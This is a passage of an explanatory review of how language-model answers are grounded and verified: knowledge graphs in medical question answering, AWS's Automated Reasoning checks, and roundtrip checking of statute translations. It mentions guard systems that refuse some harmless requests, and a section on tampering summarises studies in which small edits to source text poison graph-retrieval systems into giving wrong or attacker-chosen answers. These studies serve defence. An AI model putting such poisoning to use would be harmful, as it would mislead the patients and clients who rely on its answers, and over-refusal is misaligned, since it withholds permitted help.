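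A basic triple cannot record a dose, which is a problem when an interaction depends on one. Suppose another drug inhibits the enzyme only weakly, so doctors allow it with a low dose of simvastatin. An interaction link between the two drugs would produce a warning at every dose, but deleting the link would also remove the warning at high doses. A developer can add a dose limit to the link, but the limit helps only if the system also has the patient's simvastatin dose.

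As with the legal tools, a right answer is weak evidence that the system used its source, because the model may have learned about this interaction in training.

### Graphs, plain text and no retrieval

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested whether a knowledge graph makes a model's medical answers more accurate. They gave four OpenAI models 150 to 200 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without links from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. The graph changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The strongest model scored 92.7 per cent alone and 92.0 per cent when it could use the results of graph queries.

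They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases. Without it, the models scored 21 to 23 per cent on four-option questions, about what guessing would achieve. With it, they scored 99 to 100 per cent. But in a separate test on invented facts, pasting the source text into the prompt also gave 100 per cent. The models needed the missing facts, but supplying them as a graph rather than as text made no difference to accuracy. The questions were simple look-ups, the easiest kind for either method. The researchers work for the company behind the graph database they used, which makes their negative result on public knowledge more convincing.

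A specialist subject may fall between these extremes. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a system that reports insufficient evidence when its graph cannot support an answer. On 80 questions, its mean accuracy score was 3.05, against 2.02 for a language model alone. The comparison did not include a model given the same facts as plain text, so the gain may again have come from the facts rather than the graph.

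*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), from the Mayo Clinic, provides the most useful direct comparison. It compares three systems built from the same aftercare document and language model. One retrieved through a graph, one retrieved plain text, and a hybrid did both. Three clinicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer, judged the replies to 250 questions written by the study team. Some questions were off-topic, to test whether a system would decline to answer.

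| Questions | Graph only | Text only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (250) | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Routine and emergency (220) | 50.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Emergency alone (20) | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Off-topic (30) | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

The graph-only system answered 90 per cent of pain management questions correctly, but only 20 per cent of those on nausea, 20 per cent of those on travel and none of those on diet. Questions on these last three topics tend to need several instructions explained together. The system also retrieved the text behind its links, and found nearly as many passages per question as the text-only system, but the links may have led it to less useful passages. More worryingly, it declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the time, so patients would have had little warning that its answers were poor.

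The hybrid beat the text-only system on five questions, three of them off-topic, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 45 per cent of cases, the hybrid's final answer was the text-only system's answer. Both systems failed to refer a patient with a suspected blood clot for urgent care. Prabha and colleagues built a deliberately simple graph, with eight types of entity and five types of link, and expect a better one to score higher. They tuned all three systems on 50 of the test questions and did not test the model without retrieval.

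Graphs look more useful when the evidence is scattered. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared plain retrieval with seven graph systems on questions about cancer guidelines. On simple facts, plain retrieval scored 64.7 per cent and the graph systems scored between 38.6 and 66.3. On questions that required combining several facts, the best graph system scored 62.0 per cent and plain retrieval 58.6. The gap was much wider on the same kind of question about old novels, where the best graph system scored 53.4 per cent and plain retrieval 42.9. For these questions, plain retrieval found 86 per cent of the necessary evidence in the guidelines but only 64 per cent in the novels, which left more room for a graph to help.

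These rankings depend heavily on the set-up. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored 38.6 per cent on the medical fact questions in that study, but *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reran the benchmark and reports 65.5 per cent in one mode and 55.1 in another. That change is far larger than the gap between plain retrieval and the best graph system.

Retrieving plain text does not always help either. Across seven biomedical datasets, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found an average gain of at most 1.18 points over no retrieval, and smaller models often did worse with retrieval. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) also found that retrieval hurt two small models, but reversed this by having them build a small graph from the retrieved documents before answering. The best results were about 2 to 8 points above those without retrieval. The method involves extra training, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.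 With a larger model, *Hybrid-IR* (2026) gained almost nothing from simply combining graph and text retrieval, scoring 78.7 per cent on exam questions against 78.5 for a single method.

The best reason for a hospital to connect a model to a knowledge graph or to text is to supply information the model could not have learned in training, such as local protocols. Public exam questions hardly test the use of such information. The argument for choosing a graph over text depends more on being able to check individual links, which helps little if too many of them are wrong.

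### Errors in the links

Two studies have measured error rates for machine-extracted links. For *MEDAKA* (2025), people checked 3,549 links that a language model had extracted from 100 drug leaflets, and found 96.6 per cent correct, 2.5 per cent partly correct and 0.9 per cent wrong. Outside medicine, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4 per cent of 6,014 links were faulty. Most of the faulty links were loosely related to the source but not stated in it, while a few had a distorted meaning or direction.

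*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with research papers on diabetes. A general-purpose language model produced a graph with a factuality score of 40.2 per cent, while the team's small specialised model reached 69.8 per cent. Cleaning raised the scores to 55.6 and 76.9 per cent. Leaflets are probably easier to extract facts from because they state them in a fairly regular form, and the studies also measured errors differently. A hospital therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on other documents will apply to its own.

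The chance of an error also grows with each link in a path. If 96.6 per cent of links are right and errors are independent, both links in the simvastatin example will be right about 93 per cent of the time. If 69.8 per cent are right, that falls to about 49 per cent.

A link can also be true without having a source. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians rated 50 links that a model had inferred, and the average score for correctness was 4.84 out of 5. That is reassuring about the links' medical accuracy, but the clinicians were judging from general knowledge. An auditor without their training would need a source passage to check each link against.

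Expert curation doesn't remove the problem. Lee, Minshall and Lau report that SNOMED CT's editors have retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous and 9,041 as outdated. One of the researchers audited 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition and found at least one potential issue in 38 of them. The issues were mostly incomplete or inconsistent descriptions and departures from editorial rules, and none was classed as a factual error.

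Older audits found more serious gaps. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* reports that, among SNOMED CT's eye findings, 25 per cent of sampled concepts in one group and 44 per cent in another lacked a relationship. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* gives error rates of 8.8 and 15.4 per cent for two groups of procedures. Each audit covers a small part of the vocabulary, and none gives an error rate for the whole.

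One missing link can hide most of the patients a search should find. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, searched the records of about 7 million US patients. SNOMED CT did not list osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee, so a search for the broader term found 47,552 patients instead of 660,907. A warning attached to that term would have missed 93 per cent of its intended patients. A wrong link made a search for disturbed thought content return 212,681 patients, only eight of whom belonged in the results. Other defects made almost no difference. For example, a missing link for infected blisters left out 77 of 29,885 patients.

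An explicit structure does help here, because programs can search it for likely gaps. In *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, experts confirmed 118 of 150 suspected missing links. Repairs take time, though. Hao and colleagues gathered 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in earlier studies, and SNOMED CT's editors had fixed 45 per cent of them by September 2023.

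A system can also try to fill a gap in the graph while answering. If it asks a language model for the missing fact, the model may invent one. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) instead predicts the link from patterns in the rest of the graph, and does better than comparable methods when facts are missing. But a predicted link is still a guess, and a medical system should label it as one. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes measuring how many filled-in links have no supporting passage.

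A buyer can test for the problem before relying on a graph. *MissDiag* (2026) removes selected links and compares the same system's answers before and after. In the simvastatin example, a tester would delete one of the two links and check whether the system reports that it lacks evidence, answers from the model's training, or labels the combination safe.

### Tampering with the source text

Some wrong links are deliberate. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed 60 of a text's 134,072 words, less than 0.05 per cent. When Microsoft's GraphRAG built its graph from the altered text, its accuracy fell from 95 to 50 per cent, and the accuracy of a second system, LightRAG, fell from 90 to 45 per cent. In a separate experiment, changes aimed at particular questions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 91 per cent of the time.

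None of the texts was medical, and each had only 20 to 30 questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a drop of 45 points is too large to be due to chance. Graph systems are vulnerable to this because they process the text once and reuse the result, so damage at that stage can affect many later answers.

The researchers tried three kinds of automatic detector, and the best caught only 12 per cent of the altered passages. The detectors checked each passage separately, and the altered passages read naturally. The damage was much easier to see in the graph. In Microsoft's system, only 28 per cent of the original links survived, although the total number barely changed (379 before, 390 after). Comparing each new graph with the previous version, link by link, might expose an attack that is hard to detect in the text, but the researchers did not test this defence. Language models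 also extract slightly different links each time, so a hospital would first need to know how much its graph changes when the text is unchanged.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that graphs offer some protection. Attacks designed for plain retrieval mostly failed against graph systems, because building the graph breaks up the planted text. The success rate of one type of attack fell by up to 80 per cent. The researchers then designed an attack for graphs that worked far better, so the protection seems to have depended on attackers not having adapted yet.

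Both studies assume that an outsider can change or add text that the system will collect, for example from public websites. A hospital can remove much of that risk by building its graph only from approved documents, limiting who can edit them and keeping fixed copies. It could also require a second independent source, or a pharmacist's approval, before accepting a new link about a high-risk drug. These controls take time, so the hospital loses some of the speed that made machine extraction attractive.

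### Tracing a bad fact to its source

Defenders of graphs can reply that a graph also records where each fact came from, so people can find and remove bad facts. Belova and colleagues argue this about their own graph, in which each link leads back to a source sentence and experts can edit the result. They consider this nearly impossible with knowledge held only in a neural network.

A knowledge graph makes bad information easier to trace and remove. If a pharmacist discovers that a link about simvastatin came from an altered web page, she can delete it and list every other link from that page. If the system logs the links behind each answer, she can also find the patients who received advice based on them. Plain retrieval allows much of this too, but a graph can identify a single statement rather than a whole passage.

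However, someone has to suspect the fact first. If an attacker has altered a page on a respected site, the record will list that site as the source, and the link may look more trustworthy than it should. The record also can't be used to trace links that have disappeared, and the broad attack by Wen and colleagues destroyed most of the original links. Restoring them requires rebuilding the graph from a clean copy of the text.

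Deleting a link may not remove its effects either. The system must rewrite any summaries that include the false fact. If the language model learned the same falsehood in training, it may still repeat it, like the legal tool that keeps giving the old filing deadline. The pharmacist should therefore ask the original question again and check that the advice has changed.

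## Amazon's service for checking chatbot answers against a formal policy

A knowledge graph can supply two correct links and still leave the language model to infer what follows from them. That inference matters even more for companies whose chatbots explain rules on refunds, leave or insurance, because one customer's answer may depend on several rules at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses a solver for this step. AWS made it generally available in August 2025. It works like the solver check in the shop's refund example, except that a language model also drafts the rules from a company's policy document.

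The chatbot still writes the answer, so the service is the kind of added-on reasoning DARPA objects to. This design does let a company use the service with any supplier's model. An, Bayless and colleagues, all but one of whom work for Amazon, describe how it works and report detailed tests in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

### Turning a policy into rules

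The customer uploads a policy document, and a program splits it into passages. A language model looks through each passage for statements that logic can express, and writes them as variables and rules. In a park's admission policy, for example, one variable records whether the visit falls in the low season, and one rule reads:

if low season, then admission fee = 0.75 × base fee

If the model produces malformed logic, the program returns the error for repair. It then combines the rules from all the passages. Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so the program merges variables whose descriptions are similar. If it mistakenly merged the date of booking with the date of travel, every deadline that depended on either could be wrong.

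Experts can then vet the rules, although the service works without this step. They can read the rules in formal notation or in structured English, which comes from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce errors. An automatic check warns them of unused variables and contradictory rules. According to AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, they also get a report that links each rule to the statements it is based on.

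Reading the rules is not enough for a long policy. An and colleagues ran the translation on a 274-page document and got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. At two minutes a rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, and the reader could still miss how the rules interact.

The service therefore also supports tests. An expert can write a question, an answer and the verdict she expects. She can also have the solver generate a scenario from the rules, then judge whether the policy really allows it. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy, whose rules depend on factors such as the down payment and credit score. If the expert disagrees with a generated scenario, the fault lies in the rules, because the solver doesn't have to translate any prose to produce it.

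AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a newer feature that can do part of the repair work by finding changes that would make the rules pass the customer's tests. This saves effort, but those tests are then no longer independent evidence that the rules are right, so a careful customer would keep some tests out of this process.

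### How the solver reaches a verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models by default each translate the exchange into premises, the facts of the case, and a claim, the conclusion. The solver compares the translations by logical meaning, so differences in wording don't matter. Each pair of premises and claim gets a confidence score, the share of the translations that support it. If two models translate an answer as "you cannot enter" and the third as "you can enter", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. Neither meets the default threshold of 3/3, so the service would report the translation as ambiguous and give no verdict.

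If all three agree, there are four possible verdicts. The examples below use a rule adapted from the paper: an employee gets parental leave if and only if she has worked for at least a year and submitted a form. M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Verdict | Condition | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C | "You have worked here for 18 months and sent the form, so you get leave." |
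| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false | "You have worked here for three months, so you get leave." |
| Satisfiable | M and P together imply neither | "You have worked here for two years, so you get leave." |
| Impossible | M implies that P is false | "You qualified for leave after three months, so you can extend it." |

To test whether a claim follows, the solver searches for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim is valid. The third answer in the table fails this test because the employee may not have sent the form. Before this test, the solver checks for impossible premises, because contradictory statements imply anything and an answer that rests on them would otherwise meet the conditions for both valid and invalid.

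The words "and only if" affect the result. The original example, "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", omits them, yet An and colleagues class a promise of leave after three months as invalid. Most readers would agree, but the sentence literally grants leave to one group without denying it to anyone else. A literal translation would therefore make the answer satisfiable rather than invalid. If no expert vets the rules, the choice of which meaning the company intended is left to a language model.

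### A senior citizen with $35.40

The paper's main example, a park's pricing policy, shows what a solver can catch. The park charges $50 for admission, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in blocks of five for $3. Anyone who uses credits can get at most 25 per cent off. A 10 per cent tax applies to the "final expense".

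A senior asks whether she can visit in the low season with $35.40. The chatbot answers that this is not enough.

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
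| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits she can get in and has about six cents left. No other number works, because 20 credits would exceed half of the fee, and with 10 she would pay $37.54, which is more than she has.

An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer, and both accepted it. The models calculated $35.75 correctly but rejected credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating what she would pay with them. Stronger models released since then may well get this right.

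The solver found the combination with 15 credits, which showed that the answer "no" doesn't follow from the policy. It rated the answer satisfiable rather than invalid because "no" is true of a visitor who buys no credits. It returned two scenarios, one in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. A chatbot could use these to write the better answer that she can visit if she buys 15 credits.

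Even this result depends on how the policy was translated into formal rules, and a solver cannot determine whether that translation matches what the park intended. The rules treat the "final expense" as everything the visitor spends, including the $9 for credits. If the park instead charges tax on the full $38.125 fee, the total with credits comes to about $35.94, and the chatbot was right to say no.

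### The main test

To measure how often the service is right, An and colleagues took 377 correct answers and 14 questions that the source documents do not answer from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They made another 172 wrong answers by altering correct ones. Removing a necessary condition gave 56 satisfiable answers, flipping yes and no gave 112 invalid ones, and merging contradictory conditions gave four impossible ones. About a third of the resulting 563 items were not valid. Because language models vary from run to run, the researchers ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had vetted.

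They counted a "valid" verdict as an approval and everything else as a rejection. Three measures matter here:

- Soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)
- Precision = correct approvals ÷ all approvals
- Recall = correct approvals ÷ all correct answers

The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. Its soundness was therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. Its precision was 94.4 per cent, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Its recall was 14.9 per cent, so it failed to approve roughly six out of seven correct answers.

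The comparison included language models that judged each answer directly against the document and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several answers from the same model. LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought are research systems that, like Amazon's service, translate text into logic.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 (5.6%) |
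| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 (7.8%) |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 (7.6%) |
| One model judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 671 | 49 (7.3%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 1,094 | 118 (10.8%) |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 76 | 1 (1.3%) |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 243 | 33 (13.6%) |
| Proof of Thought | 88.8% | 72.2% | 1,006 | 189 (18.8%) |

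Only Amazon's service and LINC reached the researchers' target of 99 per cent soundness. LINC wrongly approved just one item, but it could not translate 696 of the 1,689 items, compared with five for Amazon's service.

A checker can score well on soundness by approving very little, and one that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent. Much of the service's lead over the model judges comes from approving fewer answers. It approved less than half as many as the three judges and about a quarter as many as the single judge with extended thinking. Among the answers each method approved, the error rates are close, at 5.6 per cent for the service and 7.3 per cent for the single judge. That gap could easily be chance, because one of the two rates is based on only ten errors.

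With one translation instead of three, the service did about as well as the three judges. So the solver alone gave no visible advantage in accuracy, and the higher soundness came from requiring three translations to agree. Even so, all ten wrong approvals had passed that requirement. If the test's labels are right, either the rules were wrong or three models had made the same mistake.

### Amazon's reasons for measuring soundness

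An and colleagues say that a checker can raise its soundness score by withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day said they wanted to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval, such as a promise of an interest-free loan. When the service withholds approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a member of staff, which takes time but doesn't mislead anyone.

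This is a reasonable position, and the figure of one in 18 is too high for a good chatbot, which would make fewer mistakes than the test set, where a third of the answers were wrong. In the test, the service approved 14.9 per cent of correct answers and 1.8 per cent of wrong ones. If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers and 950 were correct, the service would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong one at those rates, so only about one approval in 140 would be wrong. But the other 857 answers, about six in seven, would need revision or a human reply, so the company may have automated little of the work.

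Two other papers suggest that systems other than Amazon's face the same trade-off. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates which facts hold in a conversation, and a logic program applies a safety policy to them. Unsafe replies fell from 22.0 per cent without a guard to 0.5 per cent with this system, and to 6.0 per cent with a model judge. The system also refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 5.2 per cent for the judge. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised guard models on applying a written policy directly and found them "far from reliable", especially where one rule depended on another.

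### "Up to 99% accuracy"

Amazon is much less careful in its advertising than in its research. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), published the following June, repeats the claim and also offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

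Neither announcement defines accuracy, and soundness is the only measure that comes near 99 per cent. Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are right, which was 42.4 per cent for the service in the main test. Approving every answer would have scored 67 per cent. If "detecting correct responses" means recognising correct answers as correct, the relevant figure is recall, which was 14.9 per cent.

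The advertised number may come from a different test. AWS published it three months before the first version of the paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), and "up to" allows for much lower results. But a bank or hospital that reads the announcement will probably expect the service to recognise nearly all correct answers. Such a customer should ask what the figure measures and which test it comes from.

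The guarantee covers only the logical step from the rules and the translated answer to the verdict. The service returns the relevant rules with each valid, invalid or impossible verdict, so an outside expert can confirm the result with a separate theorem prover. Nothing comparable covers the translation of the policy or of the answer. To find out how often those translations go wrong, An and colleagues had to test a sample and count the errors, an approach the announcement contrasts with a guarantee.

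### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The main test used rules that no expert had corrected, so it may understate what a careful customer could achieve. An and colleagues tested this on a single policy, the airline Ryanair's refund terms. They took 62 test items from the policy's own statements, a language model and three people, and labelled them by hand, 44 as valid and 18 as not valid.

The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Exceptions appear further on. The language model missed the connection and produced two separate rules:

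- if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due
- if the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due

One test answer correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that she could have a refund. Both rules apply to her and they contradict each other, so the service returned "impossible" and displayed the two rules. Anyone who reads them together can see that the first rule lacks an exception. This is a clear benefit of explicit rules, because a language model that had misread the same policy would not have shown where its mistake was. But the rules contradict each other only for passengers like her, so a test must include such a case to reveal the problem.

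Other problems needed a decision from the airline. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who waited and then flew. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. The vetting took several person-hours.

Vetting seems to have helped. Before it, the service approved 11 of the 44 valid items and 2 of the 18 others. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the valid items and none of the others. Recall rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and soundness from 96.8 to 100 per cent.

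The perfect score is weak evidence because it rests on only 18 bad answers. The true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A service that wrongly approved one bad answer in nine, as this one did before vetting, would make no errors on 18 of them about 12 per cent of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third were new to the final version. If that third included six of the 18, the upper limit based on those six alone would be 39 per cent. The gain in recall is more convincing because it rests on more items, but with the vetted rules the service still failed to approve more than half of the correct answers.

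### Revising answers until they pass

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can repair a rejected answer. An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. A language model used the service's feedback to rewrite each rejected answer, then resubmitted it. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 per cent.

Most of the gain came from satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios show the model which condition it left out. Within five rounds, revision made 69 per cent of these answers valid, along with 83 per cent of the invalid ones. It worked for only 25 per cent of answers with ambiguous translations, and the researchers found that changing the policy's variables was more effective for these. None of the impossible answers became valid, which is to be expected if the cause is usually a conflict between rules that rewording can't remove.

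The service itself checked the revised answers, so the rise to 46 per cent is in answers it approved, not in answers known to be correct. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. If each attempt had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of wrongful approval, the chance over ten attempts would be about 17 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but a soundness figure from single checks still can't be assumed to hold for repeated ones.

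In an appendix, the researchers compared the service's approvals with the verdicts of other judges. On the questions from the main test, the service approved 23.6 per cent of the answers after up to ten revisions, up from 10.5. A panel of three model judges disagreed with about 43 per cent of those approvals. A judge built on prompts from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for whether answers stick to a document, disagreed with about 26 per cent.

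The judges behind these figures make mistakes too. In the main test, the panel failed to approve 68 per cent of correct answers and the FACTS judge 29 per cent, so they might have disputed this many approvals even if every one had been right. The disagreement shows little more than that nobody has yet established the error rate after revision.

Only a small part of this experiment has human labels, the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. No answer to these should count as valid, even after revision. The service eventually approved an answer to one of them. The panel of judges passed nine when it gave the feedback and approvals instead, and the three other methods each passed all 14. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of the service's caution than the disputes between judges.

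### Where the checks do not reach

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. The user guide's example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. An auditor could notice that "fake" is missing by reading the logical translation, but not from the verdict alone.

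The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to decide what to do with a bad answer. Amazon's newer Greenlight, which is in preview, does block AI agents' actions that violate approved policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The checking service accepts only US English and does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. It also needs the complete answer before it can start, so a chatbot cannot display its reply word by word while the check runs.

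An and colleagues list further limits. Policies with numerical tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions are hard to translate without expert help, and an ambiguous pronoun alone can produce a wrong rule. The three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average and add to the cost of every answer. The researchers created most of the wrong answers in their main test through mechanical changes, which may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. Their altered version of the question set is not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

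Better language models should improve the translations, as the researchers expect, but they would also improve the model judges, so the comparison between the two will need repeating. The judges in the main test were Claude models from 2025.

Some subjects are unsuitable for this approach, however good the translation. In an article for Fortune (2025), Amazon's Byron Cook, one of the paper's authors, recommends it where people can define exactly which statements are true and untrue, as with eligibility for family medical leave. He would distrust a formal definition of a good song, or a tool that claimed to prove that a home furnace will not break. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* still lists translation from natural into structured language among the field's central problems, and testing whether a translation preserves the original meaning requires a separate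 kind of experiment.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against rules prepared in advance. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, but finds the premises as it goes. It translates each step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense.

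In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a child qualifies for benefits if under 21 and living with a parent. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. The step about his age doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the method adds a common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the model had written "at most 15", the step would fail because the premise only limits his age to 18. Checking only the final answer would miss this error, since the answer would still be right.

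Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| US tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is a good sign for the logic puzzles, where the text states all the facts and rules, but for the biomedical questions it adds only about three percentage points. Those arguments depend more on premises that the method has to supply, and the solver can check whether a conclusion follows from a premise but not whether the premise is true. Feng and colleagues use another language model to judge the premises. On the tax questions, it rated 84 per cent of the common-sense premises as acceptable and 77 per cent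 as necessary. A person can strike bad premises from the same list more easily than she could find them in the original paragraph, but she has to know enough tax law to recognise them.

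## Translating statutes into logic: an experiment on Texas law

Amazon's service and VERICOT both depend on a language model to turn sentences into logic, a step researchers call autoformalization. A solver can prove that two formulas mean the same thing, but a person or another tool has to establish that a formula means what the original sentence says.

An expert can compare the statute with its translation, but this is slow for a long statute. A second language model can do it faster but tends to overlook small errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 as such a judge and checked 50 of the more troublesome cases by hand. The model had missed a subtle error in six of them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that mechanical tests, such as working through a formula with numbers, exposed mistakes that every model judge had missed.

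In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) propose a check that relies more on a solver and needs no correct formula for comparison. They tried it on two Texas legal codes.

### The round trip

A language model translates the sentence into a formula. In a fresh call that doesn't include the sentence, the model describes the formula in English. In another fresh call, it translates that description into a second formula. A solver then searches for a situation in which one formula holds and the other does not. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

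Consider an invented traffic rule: "A driver must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, unless the road is divided and the bus is on the other side." A good translation is:

must stop if (bus flashing) and not (road divided and bus on other side)

The model might describe this as "A driver must stop for a flashing school bus if the road is undivided or the bus is on the driver's own side", and translate the description as:

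must stop if (bus flashing) and (road not divided or bus not on other side)

The formulas look different, but no combination of lights, road and position makes them disagree, so the rule passes.

Now suppose the model leaves out the divided road at the start:

must stop if (bus flashing) and not (bus on other side)

It describes this formula accurately ("unless the bus is on the other side of the road") and translates the description back into the same formula. The formulas match, so the rule passes even though both lack the condition. The rule now lets drivers pass the bus from the opposite direction on an ordinary two-lane road, where children may be crossing.

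Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an omission that both formulas share. A more basic problem is that the loop never uses the original sentence after the first translation, so if the model gets the first formula wrong and performs the later steps perfectly, the rule always passes. A disagreement shows only that one of the later steps changed the meaning.

A disagreement can still be a useful warning, because a rule that the model struggles to translate back from logic was probably hard to translate into logic too. The model may also have learned the real traffic law and restore the missing condition when it describes the formula, which would expose the omission. But with a newer model that describes formulas more accurately, more rules will pass the check, even if the model translates the original sentences no better.

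### 227 rules and two models

The researchers used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code (on matters such as passing, signalling and school buses) and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code (such as those on licences, hunting seasons and protected species). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets into logical formulas. Every formula had to use a fixed vocabulary for its code, with terms such as a vehicle's speed at a given time. The researchers drafted each vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and then edited the result.

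When the formulas disagreed, the system tried up to three rounds of repair. The researchers compared three methods:

- Random step: pick one of the three translation steps at random, repair it and redo whatever follows.
- Start over: translate the original sentence again and repeat the whole loop.
- Diagnosed step: have a language model read the sentence, both formulas and the description, name the earliest step that changed the meaning, and explain the fault. The system then repairs that step and redoes whatever follows.

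The table gives the share of rules whose formulas agreed.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start over | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Claude did best with diagnosis, while GPT did better by starting over. When Claude diagnosed GPT's translations, agreement rose to 90.7 per cent for traffic and 94.7 per cent for wildlife. Two complete reruns gave similar results, except that Claude's diagnoses no longer beat starting over on the wildlife rules.

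GPT placed the fault in the first translation in 83 per cent of its traffic diagnoses and 97 per cent of its wildlife ones. The researchers had instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they removed that instruction, the share for traffic fell from 84 to 9 per cent. Because the diagnoses depended so heavily on the wording of the request, they are poor evidence of what went wrong.

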